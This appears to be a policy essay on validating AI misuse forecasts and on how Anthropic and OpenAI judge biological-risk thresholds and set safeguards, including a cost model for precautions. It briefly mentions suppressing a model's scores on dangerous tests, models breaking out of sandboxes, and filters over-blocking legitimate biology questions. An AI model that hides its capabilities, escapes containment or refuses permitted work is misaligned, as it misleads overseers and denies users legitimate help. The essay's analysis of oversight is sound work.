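A developer that takes a high evaluation result seriously will try to prevent the misuse it forecasts, which can make the forecast wrong. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models. Without safeguards, the older model would give useful help with 200 of them and the newer one with 600. The developer's safeguards block half of the older model's useful answers and 99% of the newer one's, so the older model gives 100 useful answers and the newer one gives 6.

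Researchers who compared capability with recorded misuse would find that the more capable model was misused less. This would be true of the two models as released, but it would be a bad reason to remove the safeguards. The total harm following from attempts on the newer model would also be more than 6, because some of the people it refused would go elsewhere, as the users of the chikungunya platform did.

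Evaluators have to forecast separately what the model would do for real users without safeguards and how much the safeguards prevent. To check the first forecast, a developer could run the blocked requests through an internal copy of the model without safeguards and have experts grade the answers. This would miss what users might have asked next, but the requests would come from real users rather than testers. To check the second forecast, researchers could compare misuse before and after a new safeguard is added, including misuse of other companies' models to see whether blocked users moved to them.

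### A proper validation dataset

A dataset that could test the forecasts would need at least the following:

| Information | Why researchers need it |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluation results and a numerical forecast, fixed before release | Nobody can adjust the forecast to fit the outcome |
| Number of users and requests for each model | To turn a count of cases into a rate |
| Blocked attempts as well as successful ones | To distinguish good safeguards from a lack of interest |
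| Safeguards in force on each date | To separate their effect from the model's capability |
| User's skill, resources and means of access, with the evidence of intent | To see whether the evaluation tested similar people |
| Other models and tools used | To avoid crediting one model with another's work |
| How far the attempt got and what damage it did | To separate use from harm |
| Similar attempts without AI | To estimate what the model added |

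The dataset would also need an estimate of the misuse that companies miss. A company could have testers secretly imitate attackers and record how many of them its monitors catch. It could also compare its findings with those of outsiders. Suppose a company finds 60 operations and independent investigators find 20, including 12 the company already knew about. The company seems to catch about 60% of operations, so the total is around 100. This estimate is probably too low, because careless attackers are easier for both to find.

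An independent body would have to hold the data and apply the same definitions to every company, since a developer that chooses its own cases can make its models look safe or powerful. Privacy is the main obstacle. Anthropic argues that detecting misuse requires keeping some data, but hospitals and law firms have good reasons not to want any of their conversations stored. Companies could at least publish totals of users, blocked requests and bans without revealing what anyone wrote.

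Even with such a dataset, forecasters have to define the outcome before it happens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report. The deadline of May 2027 is clear, but people may disagree about whether the forecast came true unless Google defines "sophisticated".

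## Expert judgement in decisions to release AI models

Developers have to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone could misuse it, so they can't wait for validated forecasts. They start from capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology resembles CB-1.

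No single test score corresponds to any of these thresholds, so developers combine benchmarks with red-teaming and sometimes uplift trials. Epoch AI counted the biological evaluations in developers' reports and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The developers had published too little about the other tests for outsiders to interpret the results. Senior staff then make the decision. Under the companies' 2025 policies, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made it at Anthropic, and company leaders advised by an internal safety group made it at OpenAI.

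These developers have no rule that turns test results into a risk level, so strictly speaking they have no calculated risk level to override. Their method is closer to structured professional judgement. But they publish many of the results, so outsiders can see when a decision was more cautious than the evidence required or less cautious than some of the tests suggested.

### Stronger safeguards without proof

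In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said that its policy allowed stronger safeguards than a model was known to need, and that using them early would give staff time to improve them. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

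The policy also required the stronger standard for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that, after uplift trials, red-teaming and virology tasks, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Part of the precaution was therefore written into the policy, which is better than leaving it to whoever makes the decision.

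OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf, depended more on judgement. In July 2025, the agent became the first OpenAI product that the company classed as "High" for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the test results were mixed. The agent scored below the median PhD scientist at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and no higher than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. But it correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that required extensive literature searches, while o3 averaged 1.5.

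Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers moving between fields. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together take a model across it. This is a good reason for caution, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one may find a modest gain every time and never notice that the total has become large. OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for GPT-5's reasoning model. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers.

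### Judged below the higher threshold

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having reached CB-1, though it acknowledged it could not be fully confident they had. Decisions about CB-2 were harder, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows what they depended on.

| Automated test | Result Anthropic counts as notable | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two long virology tasks (CB-1) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
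| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening (CB-1) | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences (CB-2) | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people; a second level is above the best of them | Passed the first level |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble (CB-2) | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

Mythos 5.1 passed the first notable level on both CB-2 tests, yet Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold. This judgement departs only mildly from the results, because Anthropic had described both tests as measuring abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for the threat. The decision depended mainly on weaknesses that red-teamers reported. The model rarely produced new ideas and accepted users' poor plans. It sometimes misrepresented published findings, and it wrote protocols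 that ignored limits on space and staff.

Anthropic called all four weaknesses "disqualifying". It had given the first two as reasons for its decision on Mythos 5, and added the other two after testing Mythos 5.1. Adding reasons later is a little worrying, because testers can always find weaknesses in a model, and Anthropic has not said how mild each weakness would have to become before it stopped being disqualifying. The red-teamers also used an earlier version without refusals, in which the weaknesses were probably worse. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

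The company nevertheless applied broader biological safeguards than it had used for weaker models, restricting access to some legitimate research that could also help someone make a weapon. It kept its estimate of the model's capability separate from its choice of safeguards, just as a probation service can separate a person's risk level from the supervision he receives. It made the same choice for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several of the disqualifying weaknesses.

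In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a research problem about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Differences between the teams may explain part of the increase.

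Mowshowitz agreed with the decision because he thought one more modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold, but he had doubts about the method. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around these models' usual failures, which would suddenly increase what people can do with them, and he is not convinced that the tests would reveal this in advance. He also asked what result would have been high enough to change the decision. Anthropic had partly answered this question for Mythos Preview by saying what share of experts would have to give the top rating. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is hard to interpret without a similar figure.

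### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution can be the right choice even if it usually turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose there is a probability p that a model is dangerous enough to need a certain safeguard. If the developer applies the safeguard to a harmless model, it wastes C, which includes the value of any legitimate work that the safeguard blocks. If it releases a dangerous model without the safeguard, the cost is L, the loss that the safeguard would have averted. (A dangerous model's safeguard costs C too, so L is what remains after subtracting C.) The expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p)C with the safeguard and pL without it, so the developer should apply it when

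p > C / (C + L)

Suppose C is $20 million and L is $980 million, so the developer should act at any probability above 2%. Suppose also that it releases 20 models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and two of them turn out to be dangerous.

| Policy | Right decisions | Cost of the wrong ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard on every model | 2 of 20 | 18 × $20m = $360m |
| Safeguard on no model | 18 of 20 | 2 × $980m = $1,960m |

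The cautious policy is wrong nine times as often, but its total losses are less than a fifth as large. Meehl and Rosen's standard counts every mistake equally, so using it here would lead to choosing the worse policy.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* also argues that missing a real biological danger does far more harm than a false alarm. This justifies a safeguard only if the safeguard works. If the safeguard in the example averted $100 million in harm instead of $1 billion, the developer would need the probability of a real danger to exceed 20% to justify using it, and a 10% chance would no longer be enough.

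The cost of false alarms can also be large. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that the filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If such a change reduced C in the example from $20 million to $3 million and the safeguard still averted $1 billion, the developer should act at any probability above 0.3%. More precise filters therefore strengthen the case for precaution. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 has about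 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 and equally robust safeguards.

The formula is open to abuse, since a large enough L would justify a safeguard against almost anything. A developer that calls every decision a precaution also never has to admit that it misjudged the danger. Developers should therefore record their estimate of p separately from the decision, so that others can check the estimate against later evidence.

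### How far the evidence on overrides applies

In criminal justice, predictions usually became less accurate when officials overrode risk scores, but researchers could show this only because they had records of later offences. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, so there is no evidence that developers would do better by following their benchmarks mechanically.

Red-teamers also notice things that benchmarks miss, such as a model's failure to challenge a bad plan. Similarly, officers who use STABLE-2007 alongside Static-99 consider risk factors that Static-99 omits. But the weight of each factor in STABLE-2007 is fixed, whereas Anthropic's staff decide case by case how much weight to give red-teamers' ratings.

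Unlike a probation officer, a developer has a commercial interest in the result. It loses customers if its safeguards are too strict, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose the developer in the example bore all of C but only 5% of L. If it considered only its own losses, it would apply the safeguard only when the probability exceeded 29%, instead of 2%. SecureBio warns that once test results affect releases, a company could suppress a model's score on a dangerous task while the underlying ability continues to grow.

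The developer also writes the thresholds. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold from models that could significantly help threat actors develop new weapons to models that could replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new threshold is harder to reach, and that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in its policy. He is right about the threshold, because a model can greatly help a team without replacing its best scientist. The narrower definition may still be defensible if a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to new weapons. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, so outsiders should examine it before the company relies on it.

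Playing down a danger isn't always in a developer's commercial interest. The biologist writing for Cremieux thinks Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and such claims could make a model seem impressive. They can also harm the company. After the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, the same writer argued that Anthropic was partly to blame because it had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less about the risks of their models.

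Judgement matters more as models approach the top scores on the available tests. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience using the model and on internal measures of research speed, many of which it removed from the public version of its August report. These decisions concern AI research rather than misuse, but the biology tests are reaching the same point. Anthropic also plans to drop the DNA-screening test, though in this case because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

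### Ways to discipline the judgement

A developer could announce before testing which results would change its decision, as Mowshowitz wants. This would prevent it from choosing its reasons after seeing the results. But it could then train or test a model to score just below the threshold. SecureBio adds that real-world usefulness can jump at a level of performance that nobody can identify in advance, so a threshold set beforehand may be in the wrong place. A developer could reduce both problems by committing to a range of tests, including some that outsiders keep private, and by allowing later evidence to make its decision stricter but not more lenient.

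People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is a published number. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is met when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold and possibly threefold. He thinks Anthropic was wrong to say that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. The number at least makes the disagreement clear, whereas nobody can say how close a model's "strategic judgement" is to the level required for CB-2.

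Another proposal is to add warning levels between the existing thresholds. gentic.news argues that the shortage of good evidence biases decisions towards "not crossed", since a developer needs strong proof to declare that a model has reached a high threshold and seldom has it. Intermediate levels would let weaker evidence trigger smaller precautions. They would create more borderline cases, but each mistake would matter less. A simpler remedy is the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, which requires a developer to apply the safeguards unless it can show that the model is well below the threshold. With very capable models, though, that rule could require the strictest safeguards permanently.

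SecureBio proposes using a few large uplift trials to find out which cheap tests predict success in a laboratory. If a trial showed that novices failed because a model suggested the wrong materials, evaluators could test the next model for that error. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build, compared with millions for a good trial, so developers could run such tests on every new model. The trials would help evaluators interpret benchmark scores, somewhat as a norm group helps assessors interpret a risk score. But the tests may not predict success for newer models or more skilled users, and researchers would have to repeat the trials to find out.

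Outside reviewers can challenge a developer's reasoning even when no outcome can settle the question. METR examined non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Such a review is valuable because the reviewers can contradict the company in public, but the company still controls what they see and can release the model anyway.

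Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for giving the government the power to block a release if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. That would take the final decision away from the company that profits from the release. The biologist writing for Cremieux fears that officials would require every new model to have filters like those Fable 5 had at launch, which would slow the search for new treatments. Officials may well be too cautious, since the public would blame them for an attack but rarely for a treatment that nobody discovered. A law could require them to publish their estimates of p, C and L for each decision, so that scientists could challenge an estimate of C that left out the research a safeguard would block.
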